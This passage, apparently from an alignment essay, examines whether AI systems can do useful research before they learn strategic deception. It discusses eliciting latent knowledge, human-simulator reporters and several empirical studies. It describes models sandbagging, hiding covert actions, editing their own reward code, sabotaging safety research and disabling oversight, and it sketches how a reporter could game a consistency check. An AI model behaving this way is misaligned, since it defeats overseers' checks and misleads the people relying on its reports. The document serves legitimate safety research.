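The race argument depends on useful research arriving before strategic deception, but situational awareness is the part of strategic ability least likely to arrive late. Cotra described a spectrum of situational awareness. At one end are the simple programs that control video game characters, which give no sign of knowing about a world outside the game. GPT-3, released in 2020, would identify itself as a language model trained by OpenAI when given certain prompts, but it could not consistently use such facts to predict text about its own design. Cotra placed Alex much further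 along and compared it to a junior lawyer who knows that how much they drink after work will affect whether they make partner.

She expected a model to gain this knowledge by doing the research. A model that automates machine learning research has to design training for models much like itself, including their reward signals. Alignment research uses much of the same knowledge. Developers could try to hide the model's situation from it, but Cotra thought a model that capable would still find clues, and that hiding all of them would destroy much of the model's economic value. If she is right, the ability that proponents of the race argument hope to get first comes with part of the ability to deceive.

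By 2025 models were increasingly able to tell when people were testing them, and tended to behave better when they noticed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released by Anthropic that year, could often guess exactly what a test was for. A system that recognises when it is being checked is therefore no longer just hypothetical, though this doesn't show that the model had a plan.

In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on tests of whether models take covert actions, which means doing something they shouldn't and concealing it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini both did so, o3 more often. Some of the tests looked for deliberate underperformance, and models sometimes underperformed on purpose even when the prompt gave them no goal to pursue. Further training made covert actions rarer but did not eliminate them.

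Researchers disagreed about how to interpret this. Sceptics replied that the behaviour was rare in most of the tests, and that in some it was unclear what the model was supposed to do. They also argued that a model is less dangerous if it schemes only occasionally, because other copies will usually report it. Others held that the tests of underperformance had ruled out confusion, and that the behaviour was mild only because the models lacked the skill to do anything worse. Both sides could agree that the models of 2025 did not scheme consistently.

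More capable models have since replaced these, so the findings show which abilities models had by 2025, and current systems may be able to do more. The findings are already evidence against a strict version of the race argument, in which useful research comes before any strategic ability. Some defenders say the chain could start with a system that people can trust with year-long research projects. But models that still cheated on hour-long programming tasks could already recognise many tests, and sometimes hid what they were doing.

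A looser version requires only that AI systems do useful research before they can scheme consistently and competently. It probably has the best chance of working if developers keep models from forming long-term goals, since it seems so hard to keep them from becoming aware of what they are. Carlsmith thinks that a good deal of valuable work on alignment, interpretability and security may not require a model to pursue anything over a long period. Developers could train models for such work on short tasks, which would make them less likely to develop long-term goals, and the models might then be safe to use even if they knew what they were. But a company that wants an AI system to make as much money as possible over the next year has a reason to train it to pursue distant results, and Carlsmith expects such a system to be more likely to have goals that extend beyond the episode.

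### Before anyone schemes

Even if the timing works out, the argument also requires that overseers can rely on systems that lack strategic ability. Those systems must either not misreport or misreport only in ways that overseers catch. The argument's defenders rarely argue for this premise.

Carlsmith calls models without situational awareness "comparatively non-worrying" because they know very little about the world and so are less able to gain power or deceive people about their motives. This is a good reason not to expect a takeover from them, but a much weaker reason to expect their answers to be true. A human simulator can misreport what it knows without situational awareness or any motives to hide.

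A system could also have a great deal of latent knowledge without situational awareness, and so without knowing that it is a neural network. Christiano and colleagues imagine a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training it to predict how a protein folds might take far fewer resources than training a model that can explain why. They can imagine biology reaching a point where the best way to understand living things is to train large networks to predict them, even though people might understand nothing about those networks except how accurate their predictions are.

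People can surely detect and fix obvious misalignment, as Apollo Research says, but contrasting it only with scheming leaves out false answers that are neither obvious nor planned. In the example of the 100 checks, the overseers could find out the truth. But if they have only their own judgment to go by, a human simulator passes every check without needing the concept of a check, whereas the schemer had to recognise each one.

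Defenders could reply that early systems will know little of importance that people don't, or that debate and similar methods will let people follow every step that matters. They could also say, as Carlsmith suggests, that much alignment research will be fairly straightforward experiments whose results people can check. Any of these replies may be true, but they are claims about how well people can judge the work, and they would need evidence even if no AI system ever schemed.

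## What abilities misreporting requires, and where strategy begins

A human simulator needs a model of how people reason from what they see. In the version built on Bayes nets, it stores the person's whole network, including how likely the person thinks a theft is and what they would expect the camera to show after one. The simulator needs no situational awareness, and its answer doesn't depend on what people will do after hearing it.

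A human simulator's false answers count as misreports only when the predictor has information that people can't see. If the video shows a thief carrying the diamond away, the human simulator reports the theft. If a trick fools both the person and the predictor, the human simulator and the direct translator both give a false answer, but neither misreports, because the predictor has no correct information to report. The amount of misreporting therefore depends mostly on how much more information the predictor has than the person. Christiano and colleagues point out that a human simulator uses little of the predictor beyond its video, so it works with many predictors. Developers could attach the same human simulator to a better predictor and get more misreports without making the reporter more sophisticated.

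Modeling people takes memory and computing time. Christiano and colleagues tried to raise those requirements enough that training would produce honest reporting instead.

### Penalties on the human simulator

Their method changes what training minimises. Instead of only the loss on the reporter's answers, training minimises

loss + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. They assume that the labels contain no errors, so both reporters have the same loss and the one with the lower penalty wins.

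A penalty on complexity can favor a direct translator over a human simulator, but this advantage may disappear as the predictor's network grows. A human simulator has to store every human concept and how it depends on the others, while a direct translator only has to store what each concept corresponds to in the predictor. However, the direct translator grows with the predictor's network, while the size of the human simulator depends only on the person's. For example, a translator that reports how many people are in a room is short if the predictor represents the room as solid objects, longer if it represents molecules, and longer still if it represents atoms or fields.

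In the Game of Life version, the direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object people recognise, so its size is proportional to the number of cells. The human simulator stores only how the objects behave, which takes relatively less space as the patterns get larger. Christiano and colleagues admit that the example with layers of physics is unrealistic and could not go on indefinitely. But they think translation may already be complicated for existing models, because their inner workings look so complex.

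This matters for the bootstrapping argument. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a human simulator takes 10 million parameters with either predictor, while a direct translator, which reports honestly, takes 1 million for a small predictor and 30 million for a large one. The penalty would then select the direct translator for the small predictor and the human simulator for the large one. Developers who had tested the penalty only on the small predictor would have good reason to trust it.

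The human simulator may be even easier to implement if the system already contains a model of people. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a post based on work with Christiano, compares two ways of turning a system's internal conclusions into words. The honest way has to map each question onto the system's own concepts. The other way treats the question as a string of characters, uses the system's model of a person to look up the reply, and repeats it without having to interpret the question.

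According to the post, honest reporting can very plausibly make up this disadvantage, because a model of people already contains a lot of information about language that an honest reporter could reuse. Reusing it would be hard if the system represented people as collections of neurons, since it could not easily work out the meaning of a sentence from them. And if the system represented human reasoning including its biases, the simplest thing to reuse would include the mistakes.

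A penalty on computing time targets a different weakness of the human simulator, which has to reason through the person's whole network to answer even one question, while a direct translator can look up something the predictor has already worked out. That saving might grow as predictors get larger. But if the training questions are fairly easy, the simulator's reasoning takes a fixed amount of time, and a direct translator may have to consult a large part of a network with 10 trillion variables. Harder questions would help only if the direct translator could answer them faster, and some are too hard for either reporter, such as what an encrypted message in the scene means. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about this penalty than about the one on complexity, because they could not rule out a set of training questions that would make it work.

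They also considered penalizing a reporter based on where in the predictor's computation it gets its information. The predicted video comes last, so a reporter that depends on it is suspicious. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves, and much later the screen rips. A direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. A human simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip, because that determines what a person watching the whole video would believe. The penalty therefore counts all the computation behind the variables the reporter reads. It also counts the reporter's own computation, so that the reporter can't just read the earliest variables and recompute everything else.

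The counterexample is a more careful thief, who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and then steals the real one only if he can do so undetected. After the tampering, he may or may not steal the diamond, but it is already certain that no one will ever believe he did. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it finds either a good argument that the diamond is safe or a good argument that people will think it is. Here it finds the second argument first, so it reports that the diamond is safe.

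Unlike the original human simulator, this reporter sometimes works out the truth. Christiano and colleagues think that better penalties might push training towards reporters of this type, which can translate honestly but also use shortcuts. They put the chance of achieving this below 50% but would welcome it, because developers might then be able to remove the shortcuts and keep the translator. The change is less welcome where strategy is concerned, because the part that produces false answers may also be able to produce true ones, whereas the reporter in the original SmartVault made no use of the predictor's knowledge.

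### A check on consistency

Because the human simulator is "myopic" and considers each question separately, Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing its answers across many scenes.

In one example, a memory trick helps to corrupt the vault's camera. The human simulator assigns a 25% probability to tampering and 25% to a safe diamond, but less than 1% to both together. If the two events were unrelated, they would coincide about 6% of the time. The human simulator makes them nearly exclusive because a person who sees a diamond needs only one explanation for it. The direct translator assigns 49% to tampering, 1% to a safe diamond and about 0.5% to both, as one would expect of unrelated events. Testers who don't understand the memory trick could still notice the strange correlation in the human simulator's answers and penalise it.

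To avoid the penalty, a reporter has to give answers consistent with its answers about other scenes. If testers choose the scenes at random, it may have to prepare for an enormous number of combinations. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory about provers, who try to convince a checker with little computing power that a claim is true. Two provers who cannot communicate have to keep their stories consistent without knowing what the checker has asked the other. Inventing such a story is generally so hard that honesty is their best strategy for a much wider range of claims than it is for a single prover. A good enough consistency check might similarly make honest answers the easiest to compute.

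But a reporter could also learn to pass the check. Christiano and colleagues sketch how:

1. It starts with the human simulator's answers.
2. It looks for pairs of facts, such as tampering and a safe diamond, whose answers would show a telltale correlation.
3. It changes those answers to push the correlation the other way, without changing what it predicts the camera will show.
4. It repeats this until the gain from looking consistent outweighs what it loses by departing from the person's answers.

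The result could look more consistent than honest reporting, since people's concepts contain errors and an honest translation into those concepts would reveal some of them. Finding out in which direction the person is wrong takes the most computation, because it seems to require running the predictor many times. However, a rough model of the world might be enough. If the person's network has size N and the predictor's is a trillion times larger, a model of size 2N could reveal many of the person's errors with far less computation than running the predictor.

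Christiano and colleagues say this argument is far from watertight and that some consistency check may well favour the direct translator.

Still, unlike the reporter that fails the check, the one that passes anticipates how a set of answers will look to testers and changes some of them for that reason, even where the change takes them further from what a person would say about the single scene. This is close to planning, but the reporter need not have an aim beyond the check or any idea that it is in training. Gradient descent could in principle build the four steps into it as a fixed routine, much as evolution gave the opossum its habit of playing dead. But a fixed routine works only against the check it was built for. If testers kept changing their checks, the reporters that survived would increasingly be ones that could work out for themselves what a new check tested for.

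A safeguard can therefore make the misreporting that gets past it more sophisticated. This might help the race argument, because a weak system that can't manage the elaborate routine may have to answer honestly, and overseers could use it during that time. But as systems improve, passing the check becomes weaker evidence of honesty. If the strange correlations disappear, developers can't tell from this alone whether they have an honest reporter or a better misreporter.

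Christiano and colleagues treat systems that themselves learn to optimise as a separate difficulty, and they don't know whether it will be easy or most of the problem. They mention that a powerful enough model would probably know whether a scene could have appeared in its training. If it answers by reasoning about how to get a low loss, it might behave well on every scene that could have appeared and badly on the rest. Such a model would have part of the situational awareness that schemers need, and could have acquired it by trying to answer questions well.

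### The randomizing reporter and its relatives

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ways to get honest reporters. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. It described a possible counterexample for each main family of proposals.

One of these families started from the fact that only the direct translator tells apart the two worlds that look identical on camera. Training could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. But a reporter can earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers. Suppose a person who saw the video would think tampering and a safe diamond equally likely. The reporter picks one of the two stories at random and tells it in full. Its answers now differ between worlds that look the same, but they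 don't depend on which world is real.

Other proposals had counterexamples that required more of the reporter:

| Proposed training | Reporter that gets round it |
|---|---|
| Penalise a reporter if developers can easily adapt it to predict human behaviour | A human simulator scrambled so that nobody can adapt it to anything else |
| Reward answers that help a second AI system, for instance to guess the predictor's internal state | A reporter that passes information to the second system through its choice of answers to questions people can't settle |
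| Alter the predictor's state so that the reporter changes one answer, then ask people whether its other answers are plausible | A reporter that detects the alteration and answers as a person would about an imaginary case |
| Let the predictor hand over some of its work to a model of human reasoning | A reporter that describes an imaginary computer in the room, so that the model carries out whatever calculation the predictor needs |

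The randomizing reporter behaves in a more complicated way than the original human simulator, but it is no more strategic, because it doesn't try to make anyone believe one story rather than the other. The reporter that detects alterations is more worrying, because it answers differently when somebody is probing it than in ordinary use. From the outside, this would look like a system that recognises tests, but the reporter only has to detect a particular signal in the predictor and needs no concept of a test. Overseers who found such behaviour could not infer that the system understood its situation.

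One proposal, which resembles the chain in the bootstrapping argument, is to train a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors. Developers would hope that the first reporter is honest and that, at each small step, updating the honest reporter is easier than switching to a human simulator. According to the Alignment Research Center, many machine learning researchers hold a similar view. The Center's counterexample is a predictor that develops a second way of predicting the world, which at first contributes only slightly to its output. An honest reporter has to learn a whole new translation for this second method, while a human simulator may be simpler to add. The system could then report honestly on what it knows in the old way and simulate people on what it knows in the new way, in which case it would have started to misreport without gaining any strategic ability.

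### Definitions that require intent and definitions that don't

Whether these reporters deceive anyone depends on the definition of deception. Traditionally, to deceive is to cause someone to believe something false. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) notes that critics find this too broad because it includes honest mistakes, and that some philosophers require the deceiver to create the false belief intentionally, knowing or believing that it is false. Ward and colleagues (2023) give a mathematical definition with a requirement of this kind, in which a system deceives someone if it intentionally causes them to believe something false that the system does not itself believe.

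Intention can be defined by a system's behaviour, without looking inside it. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates this with a game between an attacker and a defender, who may be strong or weak. The attacker does best to attack only if the defender retreats. Because the defender is usually strong, even a weak one does best to defend, since this makes it look strong. To test whether the weak defender intends to prevent an attack, suppose the attacker would stay away whatever the defender did. The weak defender would then be willing to behave honestly and retreat. This shows that it was bluffing only to prevent the attack, so it intended to prevent it.

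The same test separates a human simulator from a strategic misreporter. Suppose the owner of the vault will believe that the diamond is safe whatever the reporter says. A strategic misreporter, which gives the false answer to produce that belief, now has no reason to give it. A human simulator still gives it, because it works out what a person would conclude from the video without considering the effect of its answer.

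The verdict is less clear if the outcome in question is a good score. If developers had given full marks to every answer, training would not have favored a human simulator. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. By that standard, training and the reporter together look more like an agent than the finished reporter does. But an overseer who wants to know whether a system will look for new ways to mislead people needs to judge the finished reporter. On that reading, the simple human simulator doesn't intend to deceive. The reporter that games the consistency check may intend to, if it would drop its false answers once it could pass the check without them.

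Smith and colleagues think the risk from scheming can't be described without intentions, because an agent with no beliefs can't really mislead anyone. But they also see a practical difficulty with any account based on intent, because it is harder to attribute a stable intention to a language model than to a person or an animal. A change of context easily alters what a model seems to believe, and models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a part in it.

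Some researchers define deception without reference to intent. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) borrows a functional definition from research on animals, in which deception is a misrepresentation that can influence what the recipient does, typically to the deceiver's benefit. It uses this definition because researchers still disagree about whether language models have intentions in any useful sense. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) takes a position in between, under which a system must mislead someone while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts. The SmartVault as a whole meets this condition because its predictor represents the theft, but the human simulator alone does not meet it.

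Functional definitions are better for finding harm, because the owner loses the diamond whatever the reporter intended, but they are less useful for predicting what a system will do when its overseers change their methods. *AI Deception*, which defines deception by its effects, acknowledges that this works well for a single bluff but less well for deception that a system sustains and adapts over time. The race argument is mainly about the second type. If a functional definition covers both types, one misleading answer from any system could seem to refute the argument. A strict requirement of intent could make the argument seem to hold even when human simulators were already common.

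### Strategy as a matter of degree

The dispute is easier to handle if strategy comes in degrees. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) ranks the evidence in four levels. The lowest is a misleading output. The second is a preference for the misleading answer, and the third is a preference that depends on what the system gains by misleading someone. The highest is a strategy or objective that originated in the system itself.

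The simplest form of misreporting requires almost no ability. Shkolnikov imagines a program in which one coin toss determines whether it trades on inside information and another determines whether it admits to it. In a quarter of runs, the program trades and outputs a statement that it won't tell the user. Anyone judging these runs by their outcome would conclude that the program is deceitful, even though the second toss doesn't depend on the first.

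A language model also calculates a score for each possible next word, and the program that runs it usually picks at random from the high-scoring ones. A false answer may therefore come from an unlucky draw even when the true one scored much higher. Shkolnikov looks for a preference in the scores instead of the chosen word. To find out whether gain matters, he compares a false denial of a trade, which protects the profits, with a false admission of one, which doesn't. If a model scores the false answer above the true one only when the false answer is profitable, the gain from misleading someone probably contributes to its choice.

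He also questions whether a model had anything to hide. Suppose someone asks a model to choose a secret number between 1 and 10, plays a guessing game with it, and then asks for the number. If the model runs without randomness until that last question, it reaches the same state every time the game is repeated. If its answers then vary, it can't have chosen those different numbers beforehand. Similarly, to call an answer a misreport of latent knowledge, researchers need evidence that the system already had the information when they asked. A later statement by the system doesn't provide that evidence.

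In experiments with guessing games and simulated stock trading on two families of openly available models, Shkolnikov found cases where behaviour looked deceptive but the mechanism others had proposed for it was absent. Other experiments gave direct evidence that a model's preference for a misleading answer could depend on what the recipient knew. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, so these results need replication, but they suggest that some models had more than the most basic abilities that misreporting requires.

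The human simulator complicates this kind of test. If a second camera showed the owner an empty pedestal, the simulator's answer would change from "safe" to "stolen". Its false answers therefore depend on what the recipient can see, although it gains nothing by misleading anyone. Researchers who varied only the recipient's information could mistake it for a system that lies whenever it expects to go undetected, so they would also have to vary what the false answer achieves. The simple human simulator would then remain on the second step, while the reporter that games the consistency check would reach the third, because it changes its answers to lower a penalty.

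Researchers disagree most about the top step. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, cite tests in which leading models disabled oversight or introduced subtle errors into their work. Nobody had designed or trained the models to do this, so Starace and colleagues conclude that deception emerged as a means to other objectives. Shkolnikov is more cautious about similar evidence. In one experiment, GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and hid this from its boss. The prompt didn't tell the model to lie, but did supply the role, the pressure to perform and the tip. Shkolnikov compares such a model to someone reading from a misleading script and concludes that the experiment doesn't show that the model had a deceptive objective of its own.

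That is a fair objection to the claim that models invented deception, but it does less to show that they are safe. Shkolnikov accepts that such behaviour can be harmful wherever it came from. People learn most of their strategies from others too. A system that learned from its training data how employees hide misconduct, and applies this when given a demanding target, can defeat its overseers without reaching the top of the ladder. The third step is therefore the important one for the race argument, because from there on a system's honesty depends on what it would gain by answering falsely.

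### From gaming a reward to deliberate misconduct

If strategy comes in degrees, training that rewards less strategic behavior might lead to more strategic behavior. Two studies from Anthropic looked for something like this in language models.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that they could game in increasingly serious ways, starting with telling users what they wanted to hear about politics. The researchers then gave the models a chance to edit the code that calculated their own reward, which the models had not been trained to do. In a small share of attempts, a model edited the code, and sometimes it also hid the change. These were 2024 models in artificial settings, so the study is better evidence that milder gaming can lead to reward tampering than of how often this would happen in current systems.

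In a study with more realistic training, reported in November 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including deception and attempts to sabotage safety research. Much of this other misbehavior disappeared when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, even though it continued to cheat. This suggests that the misbehavior spread because of what cheating meant in that context, not simply because the model had earned reward by a shortcut.

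That finding makes it hard to extend either study to reporters. Both studies used general language models that could take actions and had been trained on a lot of text about cheating, and these models had learned to do things that their instructions or developers plainly did not want. If the labels contain no errors, a human simulator gives only true answers in training, and these are the answers its developers wanted, so it has no misconduct to generalise from. If the labels do contain errors, a reporter is rewarded for repeating them, which is closer to telling users what they want to hear. But neither study trained a reporter on questions that people could answer and then tested it on questions that they couldn't. The studies support the idea that simple gaming can develop into strategic behaviour in a language model, though they don't show that simulating a human evaluator is a stage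 in that development.

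## Whether trained models report the truth or what their evaluators would say

In 2021 Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* proposed a direct test of which reporter training produces. Researchers would train a model on questions that people can check, then see whether it is also honest on questions that they can't. His example is a language model that has learned to predict both English and French text but has seen few translations. Researchers ask it in English about the grammar, word meanings and speaker's tone in French sentences. The model must know something about tone, because it uses tone to predict the next word. The researchers train it only on correct answers about grammar and meanings, as if they had no way to judge tone. Bilingual speakers then grade its answers about tone.

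Christiano guessed that this would fail without further help, but thought it much more likely to work if people also rewarded plausible answers about tone. Someone who speaks no French can still tell that a definition of "en colère" doesn't answer whether the writer is angry or sad. The extra training would leave only models that answer truthfully about tone and models that make up convincing answers. Since the model already has to answer truthfully about grammar and meanings, answering everything truthfully might be the easiest thing to learn. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%.

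In the comments on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, one reader replied that rewarding plausibility is already known to produce answers that are plausible but not necessarily correct. The extra training might therefore hide the problem without fixing it.

Christiano wanted to test only a few categories of questions because he thought the real problem would have only a few. People can answer some questions quickly and others after careful thought. On a third group, careful people make mistakes that a very thorough analysis would catch, and on a fourth, they never get the right answer. Developers would need a model's honesty to carry over to the fourth group without any examples from it.

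He expected the models of the time to fail for more mundane reasons than simulating people. But he expected models to start telling people what they want to hear, in simple ways, well before deceptive alignment appeared, because a model can acquire that tendency without long-term planning or any understanding of its training. If he was right, experiments on models with little strategic ability can already be informative.

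His biggest concern about the French example was that honest answers about French sentences resemble text the model has already read, while convincing nonsense about them does not. Honest answers would lose this advantage on questions no human has answered. The same concern applies to most of the experiments that followed.

### From easy questions to hard ones

The most encouraging results come from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They gave Llama-2-70b, an openly available model from Meta, eight or ten questions with correct answers and then tested it on hard questions, such as college-level science. They compared easy examples with hard ones, and both with no examples at all. Their measure is the share of the possible gain that easy examples achieve:

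(accuracy with easy examples − accuracy with none) ÷ (accuracy with hard examples − accuracy with none).

Suppose the model gets 50% of the hard questions right with no examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones. Easy examples then produce 80% of the improvement that hard examples do.

Hase and colleagues found shares between 70% and 100% on four sets of questions, whether they measured difficulty by school grade, by number of reasoning steps or in several other ways. But the share fell when the examples were very easy. On college science questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

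Training on easy examples could even work better than training on hard ones if people labelled the easy ones more accurately. When 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, the model did better on hard questions after training on the easy examples. This supports the hope that developers can keep label errors rare by leaving out the questions that people tend to get wrong.

Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, however difficult the question is. They could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions before. They warn that the results may not extend to questions that nobody can answer reliably, such as unsolved scientific problems.

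That limit matters here because the experiment can't distinguish a direct translator from a simulator of a well-informed person. Experts had to know the answer to every test question to mark the test, so a model that gives an expert's answers scores as well as one that reports what it knows. The experiment is evidence against a cruder simulator. If the model had answered college physics questions as a third-grader would, third-grade examples would not have improved its score.

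The results for chess were less encouraging. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on the correct first moves of easy puzzles. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did about as well as models without this training, or slightly worse. They can't have been copying mistakes, since the training moves were all correct. They may have learned to play like someone solving easy puzzles, or easy puzzles may teach little that helps with hard ones.

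Neither experiment gave the models any obvious reason to mislead anyone, so their failures were probably not strategic. For the same reason, their successes don't show how a strategic model would behave.

### Strong models with weak supervisors

The main experiments by Burns and colleagues put mistakes into the labels. They first trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers. It then labelled new questions, getting some of them wrong, and they trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers. They scored the student by the share of the gap it closed:

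(student − supervisor) ÷ (large model trained on correct answers − supervisor).

A student that copies its supervisor perfectly scores 0, and one that does as well as if it had been trained only on correct answers scores 1, or 100%. The largest models used about ten million times as much computing power in initial training as the smallest.

| Task | Share of the gap closed by ordinary training | What helped |
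|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | About 25% with the smallest supervisor and largest student, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers raised the 25% to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Close to 0 with the smallest supervisors, and sometimes above 40% when the models were closer in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before |
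| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10% | Training the student on the conversations first, without the preferences, added 10 to 20 percentage points |

Students did better than their supervisors in almost every setting. This is the study's strongest evidence against pure imitation, because a perfect simulator of the supervisor could not have done better than the supervisor.

The chain of models is a small-scale version of the bootstrapping argument. In chess, using two intermediate models worked better than using none. Intermediate models helped only a little on the language questions and not at all on chatbot preferences.

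The poor result on chatbot preferences, which looks worrying because developers use such predictions to train chatbots, doesn't necessarily mean that the student failed to report the truth. The "correct" answers in that task are people's judgments.

Students also picked up some of their supervisors' mistakes. If a supervisor gets 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, a student that gets everything right agrees with it 70% of the time, so a student that agrees 80% of the time must share some of its mistakes. Burns and colleagues consistently found high agreement, often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

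Shared mistakes alone don't prove copying, because both models may find the same questions hard. The change in the student's accuracy during training is better evidence. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before the student had gone through the data once. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have closed another 15 percentage points of the gap. But finding that moment requires the correct answers, which developers wouldn't have in the cases that matter.

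A later theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), supports this view. It derives upper and lower limits on the student's error. It concludes that the supervisor must already be good and that developers should avoid training the student on the supervisor's labels for too long.

The confidence method in the table is one way to reduce copying. It changes the loss to

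(1 − α) × mismatch with the supervisor's label + α × mismatch with the student's own best guess,

where α rises to 0.75 for the largest students. The second term lets the student disagree with its supervisor when it is confident. EleutherAI, a research group, later tried a range of methods and found that only a version of this one showed possible signs of improving results consistently. It has an obvious weakness, though. If the student's best guess is already a simulation of the supervisor, the second term reinforces the simulation.

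Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. One would expect the opposite if more capable models fit their labels by learning how their evaluators go wrong. But Burns and colleagues warn against relying on this result, because their students had never specifically learned to imitate small language models, whereas a model trained on human writing has had a lot of practice at predicting people.

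### When mistakes are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues tested this concern by varying the kind of mistakes in the labels. In one experiment, the students and supervisors were linear classifiers that answered science questions using numbers from inside a language model. Each supervisor used only some of the numbers available to the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. These students did little better than their supervisors.

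The researchers then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones and flipped enough of them at random to match the supervisor's overall accuracy. Now the students were much more accurate than their labels. The theory of learnable errors predicts this difference.

Another experiment made it trivial for a student language model to copy its supervisor. The researchers added a sentence to every question stating whether the supervisor thought the proposed answer was correct, then asked the student for its own opinion. Training taught the students to repeat the supervisor's stated opinion. The average share of the gap they closed fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to about 5% with the confidence method.

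These experiments come closest to showing that misreporting needs no strategy. A linear classifier has no goals and no information about being in training, yet it learned its supervisor's mistakes when they were easy to reproduce. The language models did not need a plan either, because they could get a low loss by reading off one word.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. For a large language model, a person's mistakes are harder to predict than a word in the question, but probably much easier to predict than a small model's mistakes. Real systems therefore fall between the original experiments and the ones with trivial copying, and the frequency may change as models get better at predicting people.

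Burns and colleagues also checked whether students succeed only because they have read similar questions and answers before. They used AlexNet, an early and much weaker image-recognition system, to supervise a model that had learned from unlabeled pictures. AlexNet got 56.6% of the images right, the student got 64.2%, and the same student trained on correct labels got 74.9%. The student closed about 42% of the gap, so a model can improve on its supervisor even in a task for which its earlier training included no answers. This doesn't show whether the same holds for knowledge that people lack, since people can easily say what is in the pictures.

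### When the measurements are wrong

The evaluator can be a set of automatic checks instead of a person or another model, and a system might get good results on those checks without doing the task. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four datasets to study this.

One collection turns the diamond vault into short computer programs. Each program puts a diamond in a list, and then a protector and a robber take actions that may change the list. The program then measures the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents mention a diamond. In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector has altered the functions that report shine and contents, so all three measurements are positive although the diamond is gone.

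A trusted set contains only programs in which the measurements match the truth. An untrusted set also contains programs with tampering, and the training methods have no labels to distinguish them. The other collections have the same structure but use stories about an AI that has to make a profit, texts changed under complicated rules, and computer functions that may pass their tests without being correct.

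Roger and colleagues tried two simple methods. The first, which is close to Christiano's proposed experiment, trains a model only on trusted cases in the hope that what it learns will carry over to tampered ones. The second trains the model to predict the measurements on all cases in the hope that it will be less confident when something odd has happened. They scored each method by how often it rated a genuine success above a faked one, so random guessing would score 50%.

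On the stories, some classifiers trained on trusted cases did significantly worse than guessing, which means they tended to rate faked profits above real ones. A model trained on the correct answers was close to perfect, so the stories contained enough information to tell real profits from faked ones. On the computer functions, none of the methods closed much of the gap to a model trained on correct answers. On the other three collections, more elaborate methods did better than the simple ones, mostly by using the model's internal state.

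The results show that honest answers on easy cases can fail to carry over to cases where someone has tampered with the measurements. They don't show a model choosing to tamper. Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into the programs by hand, and in the stories an AI character plans the deception while a fairly small language model only classifies the text. The failures are therefore good evidence about how models generalize by default, although the researchers call the vault programs and the altered texts artificial.

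### When training rewards approval

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which rewards answers that people rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that models trained this way with an imperfect reward, on a question-answering task and a programming task, learned to exploit people's weaknesses and to persuade evaluators even when the models' answers were wrong.

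The researchers then repeated the training, but rewarded the model only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. The model became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, people often marked themselves as unsure because the explanations weren't convincing. The reward had depended only on the final answer, so the model had not learned to explain it well.

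The comparison suggests that the persuasion came from what the training rewarded. Evaluators who judge answers by how convincing they are might also reject the more accurate model.

If people approve of confident explanations, training makes them more common, including for wrong answers. The models may therefore have learned to give such explanations without planning to mislead anyone. A model that understood its evaluators and set out to fool them could produce the same answers, and approval ratings alone aren't enough to tell the two cases apart.

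It is also unclear how many of the persuasive wrong answers were misreports, because a model that has become better at arguing for whatever answer it reaches will argue better for its honest mistakes too.

### Whether the model knew better

TruthfulQA, a test from 2021, consists of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The larger models of the time tended to give more false answers than the smaller ones, often repeating the misconception. These errors resemble those of a human simulator, but most of the models had learned to continue ordinary text without feedback from evaluators. A model may also repeat a misconception because it appeared often in its training text and the model has no better information.

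One way to show that a model knows an answer is to elicit the answer another way. In the weak-to-strong experiments, the largest models did about as well on many language tasks with five correct examples in the prompt as they did after full training. Five examples can't teach a model much, so the models probably had the ability already. This is evidence about the task as a whole and doesn't show that a model knew the answer to any particular question.

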